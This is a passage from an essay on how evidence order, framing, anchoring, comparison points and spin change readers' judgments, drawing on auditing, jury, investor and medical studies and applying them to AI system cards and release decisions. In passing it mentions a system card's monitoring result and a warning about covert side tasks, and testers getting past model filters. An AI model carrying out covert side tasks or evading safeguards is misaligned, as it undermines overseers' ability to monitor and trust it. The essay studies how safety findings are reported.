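Knowing the subject may reduce the recency effect more than years in the job do. In Koch's step-by-step experiment, auditors with more experience of the steel industry, the client's business, showed less recency, while general audit experience made no significant difference. A virologist might therefore be less swayed by the order of evidence in the biological weapons chapter of a system card than a safety executive with a longer career. This benefit is far from certain, because it didn't appear among the 92 auditors who answered once at the end.

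A questioning temperament may also reduce order effects. Koch's team gave the auditors a questionnaire on professional scepticism, part of which covers how people handle evidence, such as whether they tend to withhold judgment. In the step-by-step experiment, auditors who scored low on that part showed a recency effect of 16.5 points, compared with 7.6 for those who scored high. The difference was only marginally significant.

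Training looks less promising. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) trained people to understand the task and assess the evidence, but still found significant recency. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as Hogarth and Einhorn's formula implies. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants practised telling hostile planes from commercial ones, with feedback after each attempt, but still showed order effects.

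Simple changes in procedure have worked better. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, found that staff auditors showed recency when judging whether a company would survive, but that a brief review of their own work removed it. In *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003), recency affected experienced auditors working alone but was not important when groups made the judgment. This suggests that a release committee may be less prone to recency than a buyer who reads a system card alone.

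Dates can also reduce the recency effect, which fell significantly in *"Order Effects" Revisited* when auditors saw dated items out of chronological order. The auditors used the dates to work out whether the company was getting better or worse. AI developers could date each test and name the model version. If a tester got past the filters in March, the developer changed them in April, and a retest in May failed to break them, the dates would let a reader work out the sequence wherever the three facts appear.

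Reviews of this research support a recency effect but leave large gaps. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, note that most studies vary one influence at a time, while real decisions combine several. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, conclude that the accounting evidence generally confirms recency, but they found no research on how time pressure changes it. That gap matters for AI if Barrett and colleagues are right that deployment decisions increasingly happen under time pressure. A deadline might make readers concentrate or make them rely on whatever they read last.

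### Jurors and whole cases

Recent work on legal evidence also suggests that waiting before judging can help. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with one side or the other going first.

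People who gave a judgment after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their verdicts also differed with the order. The order made no significant difference among people who judged each side's evidence as a whole.

This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that complex evidence produces recency whether people judge it item by item or as a whole. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a case as a whole may fit the evidence into a coherent story, which depends less on which witness spoke last. In a follow-up, 93 people judged one side's evidence item by item and then the other side's as a whole. The estimates were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this size could easily miss a modest effect.

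The people who judged item by item changed their beliefs by roughly the amount that probability theory required, given their own ratings of how strongly each item pointed to guilt. The order may therefore have changed how strong each item seemed. If so, a committee member could check their own reasoning, find it consistent, and still have been influenced by the order.

Qiao and Lagnado recruited members of the public online, so their results are weaker evidence about trained readers than the auditor experiments are. Troop and Lagnado (2025) report in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* that most other legal studies find recency effects and a few find primacy effects, and that evidence is more persuasive in chronological or story order than in random order.

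Troop and Lagnado also tested the order of whole cases. Across five studies, 1,023 people decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Typically, the order changed decisions on only one case in each pair, moving them sometimes closer to the decision on the earlier case and sometimes further away. A bank that reads several system cards in a row might have the same problem, and nobody could predict which developer would benefit.

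*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then influenced their final one. If members of a release committee write down their own judgments before seeing the testers' verdict, they may therefore be less influenced by the testers but more attached to their first impressions.

### Investors, bad news and the audit opinion

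Investors reading a company report are closer to the buyers and journalists who read a system card. In *The influence of textual presentation order and graphical presentation*, Hellmann, Yeow and De Mello (2017) gave non-professional investors a report on an invented mining company, with good news about profits and cash flow and bad news about costs and the share price. Participants who read the bad news last rated the company's performance lower than those who read it first, and adding a graph didn't reduce the effect.

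*We tracked how investors read company reports and here's how they're misled*, published in The Conversation, describes a study of 66 participants in which over 60% were less inclined to invest when the bad news came last. That figure is hard to interpret because each person saw only one order, so it can't be the share who changed their minds because of the order. The article recommends that regulators consider guidance on how companies present management commentary, and warns that a company could hide bad news in the middle and end with something cheerful.

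Putting good and bad news side by side may not remove the effect of order either. In an eye-tracking study, *The role of presentation order and orientation on information search and evaluations*, participants saw the benefits and risks of medical treatments in a table, but still tended to read all of one set before moving to the other. The study followed earlier research in which people judged treatments more harshly when the risks came last.

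Goodson's (2015) dissertation, *How Does The Audit Report's Structure Affect Nonprofessional Investors' Attention*, tested the change that auditors made with ISA 700 by varying where the opinion appeared in an audit report and whether the paragraphs had descriptive headings. When the opinion was clean, the headings made the report seem more readable to less sophisticated investors, who then considered the company's accounts more reliable and were more likely to invest. They relied more on how easy the report felt to read than on how much of it they took in. More sophisticated investors did not show this bias.

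A second experiment used an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are wrong. The effect of headings on investors' ability to notice the problem depended on where the opinion appeared and how sophisticated the investors were. This is weaker support for putting the verdict early than if moving the opinion had simply helped investors notice the problem. It also suggests that a tidy layout in system cards could make inexperienced buyers trust a model more without helping them understand its risks.

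### When placement carries information

In all these experiments, responding to the order of evidence counts as a mistake. That is correct in a laboratory, where the researcher randomizes the order, but a company usually has reasons for what it puts first.

Elliott (2006), in *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?*, studied the adjusted profit figures that companies publish alongside their official ones. Emphasising the adjusted figure influenced non-professional investors, but simply including it did not. Elliott attributes the influence of emphasis to an unintentional mental effect, because participants did not seem to reason that an emphasised figure must be more informative. *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication* (2006) reports that in this experiment and a similar one, placement affected less sophisticated investors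 but not more sophisticated ones.

The effect on non-professionals shrank when the announcement included a reconciliation, which shows how the company got from the official figure to the adjusted one. But professional analysts who saw the reconciliation considered the adjusted figure more reliable and relied on that figure more. A system card that lets readers trace each score to its evidence might similarly make the layout matter less to ordinary buyers while giving experts more confidence in the developer's preferred number, though the evidence might not justify that confidence.

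Evidence from real markets is different. In *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, Cheng, Van Buskirk and Roulstone (2021) studied companies' quarterly announcements and found that, after controlling for wording, investors responded more strongly to information that appeared earlier. If the placement had misled investors, they should have overreacted, but the researchers found no sign of overreaction and some evidence of underreaction. They conclude that investors are justified in responding to placement.

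The University of Iowa's *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* describes two announcements from AT&T, the telecoms company, that show how placement can be informative. The 2023 announcement, which reported a profit, has a headline full of numbers and plenty of bold type. The 2022 announcement, which reported a loss, has a bland headline and no bold type, and leaves the disappointing revenue and earnings until the bottom of the page. An investor who had noticed this habit could guess how the quarter had gone before reading the figures.

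Elliott and Cheng's team can therefore both be right. The habit of paying attention to what a company emphasises helps readers when managers choose the emphasis for a reason, but misleads them when a researcher chooses it or when managers exploit the habit.

Readers of system cards could use the same clue. OpenAI opened its GPT-6.2 card with mostly unwelcome findings, which is some evidence that it took them seriously. But the clue is less reliable than in the stock market, where companies report every quarter and later results show whether the emphasis was justified. A buyer of an AI model may never find out whether the finding on the first page was the one that mattered. Cheng's evidence also concerns the market as a whole, where professionals do much of the trading. Many buyers of AI models are probably more like Elliott's non-professionals.

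If a compulsory order made every developer report refusal rates third, readers could no longer infer anything from that position. The change would probably still benefit inexperienced readers, who may not know how to use this clue and would be protected from developers who know how to use order to influence them.

### From eight items to 300 pages

The auditor experiments with a stated number of items used eight or fewer, and participants received them in a set order. Hardly anyone reads a 300-page system card in order. A security manager might search for "prompt injection", read two pages in the middle and finish with the summary, even though the developer printed it first. The prediction that early evidence has more influence in long documents is therefore a poor guide to how a full card affects its readers.

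The experiments also made sure that people saw all the evidence, and Hellmann's team used the eye-tracker partly to check this. In a long report, whether someone sees a finding at all often depends on its position. A reader who gave up early on the GPT-6 Astra card never reached the section on catastrophic risks, so they couldn't weigh it at all. This is a reason to put serious findings early, and it outweighs the research on recency, which on its own would favour putting them last.

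The results apply best to the summary, which is short, mixes good and bad news, and is the part people are most likely to read from start to finish. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts the reassuring monitoring result before the warning about covert side tasks. This order probably leaves readers more worried than the reverse order would.

If the first page ends with the finding most likely to overturn the verdict, recency would also give that finding extra weight. This would partly offset a developer's temptation to make the verdict too favourable, but it could also make a sound verdict look weaker than it is.

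The order in which tests finish may matter more to a release committee than the order of the written report. Its members can receive results over several weeks and revise their opinions after each one, as people did in the step-by-step experiments. A successful attack on the model's safeguards would then count for more if it arrived the day before the decision than in the first week. Rereading the early results together before deciding would take the committee an hour or two and might reduce this recency effect, since self-review and group judgment both reduced it among auditors.

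## Whether the wording and comparison point of a score change the judgment

A release committee that rereads its early results together may correct for the order in which they arrived, but someone has still chosen the wording of each score and the comparison beside it. Psychologists have studied both choices since the 1970s, and other researchers have replicated several of their main findings with thousands of participants.

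### First numbers and later estimates

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known test of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

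People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were shown in ascending order (1 × 2 × 3...) and 2,250 when they were shown in descending order (8 × 7 × 6...). The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

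A headline score is far more informative than a random number from a wheel of fortune, so readers are right to give it some weight. Their mistake is to adjust too little when later pages give them reason to. Suppose a reader sees that a model "refused 98% of harmful requests" and then learns that attackers can try as often as they like. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Many readers would probably guess much lower because they start from 2%.

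*Judgment under Uncertainty* cites similar evidence from an experiment by Bar-Hillel. People preferred betting on one draw from a bag in which half the marbles were red (a 50% chance) to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag in which a tenth were (52%). This mistake barely reduced their chance of winning, but Tversky and Kahneman thought the same tendency would lead people to underestimate how often complex systems such as nuclear reactors fail, since such a system can fail if any one essential part does.

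In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated studies of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured each effect in standard deviations, which compare the gap between two groups with the usual spread within them. The anchoring effect ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations on four questions, such as the population of Chicago and the number of babies born daily in the United States. The original 1995 study found 0.93. Anchoring was significant in every sample.

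These anchors were deliberately much too high or too low, and few people know how many babies are born each day. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge explain some of the variation between samples. A security specialist on a release committee should therefore be harder to mislead with a cyberattack score than a journalist would be, although the study didn't test specialists.

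### Survival rates and death rates

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other group saw the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In the first group, 72% took the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. The researchers saw the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

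They explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving the first 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving all 600, so people prefer the certain gain. Similarly, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, so people gamble. On this theory, an AI company that sees a delay as a certain loss of revenue might be more willing to gamble on a release than one that sees the revenue as a bonus it hasn't yet earned.

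In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

| Stage | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
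| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), 18% of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the death figures. Cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero apparently sounds more impressive than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

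McNeil's team also found that the choice of statistic changed preferences. People found surgery more attractive when they saw average life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive or dead at each stage.

When Klein and colleagues later repeated the disease problem, they found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original 1.13. It was significant in 31 of the 36 samples. For the cancer problem, *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* describes a review in which people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they saw survival figures, though this rests on only four studies. Positive wording isn't always more persuasive. The same article describes another review in which people were slightly more likely to attend medical screening when the message was about what they would lose by staying away.

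Sometimes wording makes no detectable difference. Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020), in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, gave 91 first-year medical students three short summaries of medical evidence. Half the students read sentences such as "The treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the others read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10. The two groups were about equally ready to use the treatments. The students who read the negative version rated the treatments slightly more effective (17.3 against 15.8 on a scale from 3 to 30), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

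At least two things could explain the null result. The summaries had a section on the quality of the evidence, which may have given students a better basis for judgment than the wording of one sentence. The students also rated each treatment separately, whereas McNeil's participants had to choose between two. A well-organised system card might also protect its readers from framing effects, but this was one small trial, and nobody was trying to persuade the students of anything.

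Reporting both figures doesn't necessarily cancel the framing effect. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality rates leaned towards surgery, much like those who saw survival rates alone. So adding "and complied with 2%" after "refused 98%" may not move readers halfway towards the judgment they would make from the compliance rate alone.

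The wording of the question also affects the answer. In a 1941 survey experiment, 62% of Americans asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Klein and colleagues found an even larger gap when they repeated the experiment. A release committee's answers could shift in the same way if the chair asks "Should we allow this release?" one month and "Should we block it?" the next.

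### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose 10% of people who take no medicine break a hip within three years, compared with 5% of those who take an osteoporosis drug. A writer could accurately say that the drug cuts the risk by half (the relative reduction), that it cuts the risk by five percentage points (the absolute reduction), or that 20 people have to take it for three years to prevent one hip fracture.

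*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of 35 studies by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found that people were more persuaded by a treatment when they read the relative reduction than when they read the absolute one, by 0.66 standard deviations. They also thought the benefit was larger, though they understood the two formats about equally well. Health professionals were no less susceptible than the public. In one study, described in *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making*, patients chose between two equally effective medicines, and 57% picked the one presented with a relative figure, while 15% picked the one with an absolute figure.

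None of the studies in the review involved policymakers or measured what people went on to do, so they are weaker evidence about AI release decisions than they appear from the numbers. But medical papers tend to report the relative figure, which is more persuasive. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites an analysis of journal articles on health inequalities. Among the abstracts that gave the size of an effect, 88% gave only a relative figure and 2% gave both relative and absolute figures.

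An AI developer could truthfully announce that a new filter "halves successful attacks" if the number fell from 40 in 100 to 20, or from 4 in 1,000 to 2. The first drop would be a big improvement, although one in five attacks would still succeed, while the second might be due to chance.

Absolute figures can mislead too. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in harmful answers is only 0.2 percentage points, but across 10 million requests it means 20,000 more harmful answers. The reader needs to know both the rate and how many requests the model will receive.

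Cochrane also found that people understood the results of diagnostic and screening tests better as counts of people than as percentages. A filter that looks for attacks is a kind of screening test. Suppose a filter flags 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are attacks, the filter flags 99 of them along with 999 harmless requests, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false. This is fairly obvious from the counts, but most readers would miss it if they saw only the percentages.

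Counts may have no advantage over percentages when the results are simpler. In a second trial with 245 students and patients, Buljan and colleagues found no difference in understanding between "4 out of 10 people" and "40%" when the summary described how well a treatment worked.

### What "unlikely" and "low" mean

Describing a risk in words avoids false precision, but the writer and the reader may have different numbers in mind. Under the US intelligence standards, "unlikely" means a 20 to 45% chance and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. An analyst following these standards could call a one-in-six chance of catastrophe "very unlikely". Most people who read that phrase in a system card would presumably assume a much smaller risk. Developers who write "low" usually don't attach any range to it.

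The other labels on a scale may also change how people read a word. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people picked from a list how much television they watched. More people reported watching over two and a half hours a day when most of the options were above that amount than when most were below it, probably because they took the middle of the list as normal. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on a four-step scale, some readers may likewise have thought it was about as risky as the average model.

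Words can work better than numbers if they explain something. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a picture, based on the AI's explanation but without seeing the picture. Adding a numerical score for the quality of the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, and describing the quality in words raised it further. This is a better reason to explain a safety score in a sentence than to replace it with "low", because the score in the study covered specific qualities, such as whether the explanation matched the picture.

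Readers don't take exact probabilities at face value either. Prospect theory includes a formula for the weight people give to a stated probability *p*:

weight = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people take the probability as stated, and lower values mean more distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used 0.71, a value fitted to Americans. At that value, people treat a stated 1% as about 3.6%, 2% as about 5.8%, and 90% as about 79%. Cutting a stated risk from 2% to 1% therefore lowers the felt risk by 2.2 points, while cutting it from 1% to zero lowers it by 3.6.

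A promise to eliminate a risk is especially attractive. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that would halve the chance of catching a disease, from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common virus strains than when it was described as working in half of cases. An AI developer could similarly say that its filter "blocks every attack of type A" when types A and B are equally common and it blocks none of type B.

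Nizri and colleagues tried correcting for the distortion. Participants saw a computer's rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. When the researchers used the formula to adjust the stated probabilities, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely, although they didn't report trusting the forecasts more. Only 30 people tested each version, but a second experiment on loans gave similar results. A safety evaluator can't really use this method, because it would mean reporting 90% for an event with an estimated chance of 79%.

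### Gemini beside human experts

AI developers' charts show how much the judgment of a score depends on what it is compared with. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, mainly counted how many reporting criteria three developers met in spring 2025, but they also replotted some of the results.

Google DeepMind charted the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemical and biological tests next to those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each, which looks like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The model's scores were the same in both charts, but a policymaker would probably be much more worried by the chart that included the experts.

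Reed's team note that their redrawn chart makes Gemini look stronger against the experts than it was on one of the six tests, which covers troubleshooting in virology. On that test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one.

The human comparison is also more informative when a model scores well below experts, which is decent evidence that it lacks their knowledge. A model that scores above them may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work, an ability that a written test can't measure well. A developer that printed only the expert comparison could therefore leave readers too alarmed.

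Readers needed both a human score and a labelled range of uncertainty for the virology test, but no company gave both. Google DeepMind gave the range, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

The gap between OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 on a virology test changed with the test's format. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

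On the harder format, o3 scored nine points higher than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that it was no better. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling and so could no longer separate the two models. Someone who saw only the headline scores might think 44% was better news than 59%, since a lower score on a dangerous-capability evaluation usually means less danger. Gringras found that format could also change which model came first on a safety benchmark.

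SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The early version of the test also had slightly different questions, which might account for some of the change. OpenAI disclosed a similar issue elsewhere in the report, explaining that it had turned another multiple-choice test into an open-ended one.

### How far apart 83% and 87% are

A comparison of two scores is of little use if the gap between them could easily be due to chance. ISED Canada gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect with other similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. By the same method, a model that gets 87 right has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The second model may be better, but these scores are only weak evidence that it is.

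Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the second model is better, because both models may have answered the same questions, and comparing their answers directly can then be more precise. But even the best case for the second model isn't convincing here. Suppose it correctly answered every question the first model did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.

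Adding questions narrows a score's confidence interval, but slowly. A score of 830 out of 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 85%. Dangerous-capability evaluations often can't be that large, because experts have to write the tasks and sometimes mark them. The private test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions.

ISED Canada also warns about tests on which every model scores very high. On such a test, a developer can claim first place because its model got one or two more answers right.

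### One set of results, two summaries

In an invented example, testers send a model 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, with its filters on, and it helps with 4. The developer's previous model helped with 8 out of 200, and a rival's model helped with 1.

The testers then turn the filters off and run a simulated 40-step attack ten times. The model completes 12 steps on average and 31 in its best run. Human experts average 30. The developer calls a risk "low" if the filters stop at least 95% of harmful requests and a capability "high" if any run gets past 30 steps, so both labels apply here.

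| Choice | Favourable summary | Alarming summary |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | "Refused 98% of requests for help with attacks" | "Helped with 4 attack requests out of 200" |
| Other model | "Half the failure rate of our previous model" | "Four times the failure rate of a rival's model" |
| Interval | None | "The true failure rate could be as high as 5%" |
| Average or best run | "Completed 12 of 40 attack steps on average" | "Completed 31 of 40 attack steps" |
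| Human comparison | "Well below human experts, who average 30" | "Above the human expert average of 30" |
| Label | "Low risk" | "High capability" |

Every entry is accurate, and a committee could easily approve the model after reading one column and hold it back after reading the other.

The first row shows a pure framing effect. A reader told that the model refused 98% can work out in a few seconds that it failed on 2%, so the developer has hidden nothing and a careful reader can undo the effect.

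The other rows are worse because they leave information out. Even a reader who is good with numbers can't work out from an average of 12 steps that one run reached 31, or from "half" that the numbers were 4 and 8. A reader with no psychological biases would therefore still reach different conclusions from the two columns.

Both comparisons with other models are also weak, because they rest on gaps of four and three answers out of 200, which chance could easily produce. The interval for the model's own failure rate runs from 0.8% to 5%. The favourable summary omits this interval, which would make a reader doubt "half", and the alarming one gives only the upper end.

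Whether the average or the best run matters more depends on the decision. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one good run, so for a general release the committee should pay more attention to the best run of 31 steps, and to how well the filters would hold up against repeated attempts. A security firm that wants the model to probe its clients' defences every night would care more about the average of 12.

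## Whether readers follow the summary or the evidence behind it

A committee member who read only the favourable summary of those invented cyberattack tests could still ask to see all ten runs, but few readers of a 200-page system card will do anything like that. Similarly, clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read a medical article's abstract as its full text, according to evidence cited in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Medical researchers have therefore run a kind of experiment that AI safety lacks, in which readers get the same results with different summaries.

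### Spin in trial abstracts

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, the main measure on which they will judge the treatment. If the treatment does no better on that measure than chance could explain, the result is "nonsignificant", and an accurate abstract would report that. A spun abstract draws attention to something more positive. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) defines spin as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results so that readers see them more favourably. Spin may be unintentional.

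Yun's team reproduce an abstract from a breast cancer trial that compared a new treatment with an existing one in 400 patients. The primary outcome was the time until the disease got worse. The new treatment's effect on the rate of worsening could plausibly have been anything from a 26% cut to a 14% rise. The published abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the existing one, with results slightly in its favour. A neutral version, written later for an experiment, concluded that it was "not more effective". It also gave the death rates, 35.4% with the new treatment and 33.5% with the old, which the published abstract had left out.

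Spin is common when results disappoint. Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on spin. Five of these measured it in the abstracts of trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, and the median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5%. In a sample of 43 wound-care trials, 32 reported at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

A disappointing result seems to predict spin better than a commercial sponsor does. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 14 of 22 blood-cancer trials that missed their primary outcome and in 9 of 46 that met it. Spin was more common in trials with only nonprofit funding than in those with industry money, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Independent AI testers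 may therefore also be tempted to spin their results, for instance after spending months on a test that found nothing.

Spin is also harder to identify in a system card than in a trial abstract. Developers rarely say in advance which test is the main one, so readers can't easily tell whether the summary avoids it.

### How much spin moves readers

In 2014, a team led by the French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron tested whether spin affects experts. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, all with nonsignificant primary outcomes and flattering conclusions, and wrote a neutral version of each at nearly the same length. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians who had published, run or reviewed research to read one abstract in either its published or its neutral version. The table shows the clinicians' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, as given in The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’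 Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

| Question | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Spin raised the perceived benefit by 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The effect is probably real but small, and it could be close to zero. Even with spin, the average clinician thought a benefit was fairly unlikely.

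The lower rating for rigour suggests that some readers noticed something wrong, but as a group they still had a better opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected that opinion, but the experiment covered only the abstract.

A later trial in Japan found no such effect. Shinohara et al. (2017) analysed the answers of 567 primary care doctors, each of whom read one of five abstracts with either its original, overstated conclusion or a plain one. The two groups' ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by only 0.07 points, and the confidence interval was narrow enough to rule out even a small effect. However, the doctors noticed the overstatement and rated the overstated conclusions almost one point less valid.

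The trials probably differed because of what readers could check. Boutron's team removed spin from the whole abstract, including places where the authors had left out unfavourable results. Shinohara's team changed only the conclusion and reported the primary outcome in full in both versions. About 42% of the Japanese doctors said they normally read the conclusion first, but more than 60% said they relied most on the results when rating the abstract. An overstated conclusion may do little harm if the abstract also reports the result that contradicts it.

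This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the trials also used different kinds of doctors and different abstracts. Some of the Japanese study's overstatements were mild. One of the original conclusions explicitly said that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms. Only 11% of the invited doctors visited the study's website, and they may have been unusually keen readers of research.

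If the explanation is right, leaving a result out of an AI launch announcement is more dangerous than describing one with an enthusiastic adjective. The Opus 5.5 highlights praised the alignment audit but gave no refusal result for readers to weigh against that praise.

Some doctors spotted the overstatement better than others. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalyzed the Japanese data and counted a doctor as correct if they rated an overstated conclusion below 5 for validity, or one that wasn't overstated at 5 or above. For overstated conclusions, 67% of the doctors who had led clinical research were correct, compared with 49% of the others. Doctors who had practiced longer did worse.

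When the conclusion was sound, only half of the researchers rated it as valid, compared with 60% of the other doctors, so their advantage came partly from being more sceptical in general. A release committee of strong sceptics might likewise see through a flattering summary but also distrust an accurate one.

### Patients reading the news

Spin had a much larger effect on patients. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave 900 members of an online patient community a news story about a drug, either nearly as published or rewritten without spin. Readers rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

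| Research in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Early trial in patients | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Large randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

These differences are two to three times as large as the difference found among clinicians in 2014. Boutron's team suggest this is because clinicians have more experience with research, and because abstracts give readers more figures to judge by than news stories do.

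The comparison overstates the effect of removing spin, though. The researchers deliberately picked stories with a lot of spin, and they added cautions to the neutral versions, such as a sentence saying that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients.

Boutron and colleagues also cite an analysis of 534 press releases and the news stories based on them, which found that the spin in the stories came mainly from the press releases. An AI company's launch post is the nearest equivalent to a press release, and journalists who start from it are likely to repeat its omissions.

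### Caveats and headings that changed nothing

Adding a standard warning to an otherwise unchanged summary may have no effect. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians abstracts of systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. Half the abstracts had a limitations section of one or two sentences just before the conclusion. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

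The wording may be part of the reason. One of the added sections described the review as "limited by the small sample sizes and methodological quality of the included studies", which is true of many reviews. Clinicians probably assume this already, and their confidence was low to begin with. The warning about drugs tested on animals included a number that patients were unlikely to know. A system card's statement that tests can't capture every risk is closer to the first caveat. Aaveat such as "Nobody has repeated the test since the developer changed the filters" is more specific, and a committee can follow it up.

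In *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?*, Wager, Altman and colleagues (2016) showed 144 doctors and students an abstract about an invented painkiller. The title stated either that the drug reduced pain or only that the trial had compared it with a placebo. Readers who saw the first title were no more confident that the drug worked. This is mild reassurance for people who want the verdict in the heading, but the invented trial did find that the drug reduced pain, so the experiment can't show what happens when a heading claims too much.

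Disclosing who funded a study may not make readers much warier of it. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large impact on general practitioners' confidence in drug trials. Similarly, buyers may not be more skeptical of a safety verdict when the developer wrote it.

### Summary-of-findings tables

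Cochrane reviews now often include a one-page "summary of findings" table near the front. It lists the most important outcomes, including harms, with the results for each and a rating of how good the evidence is, based on a system called GRADE.

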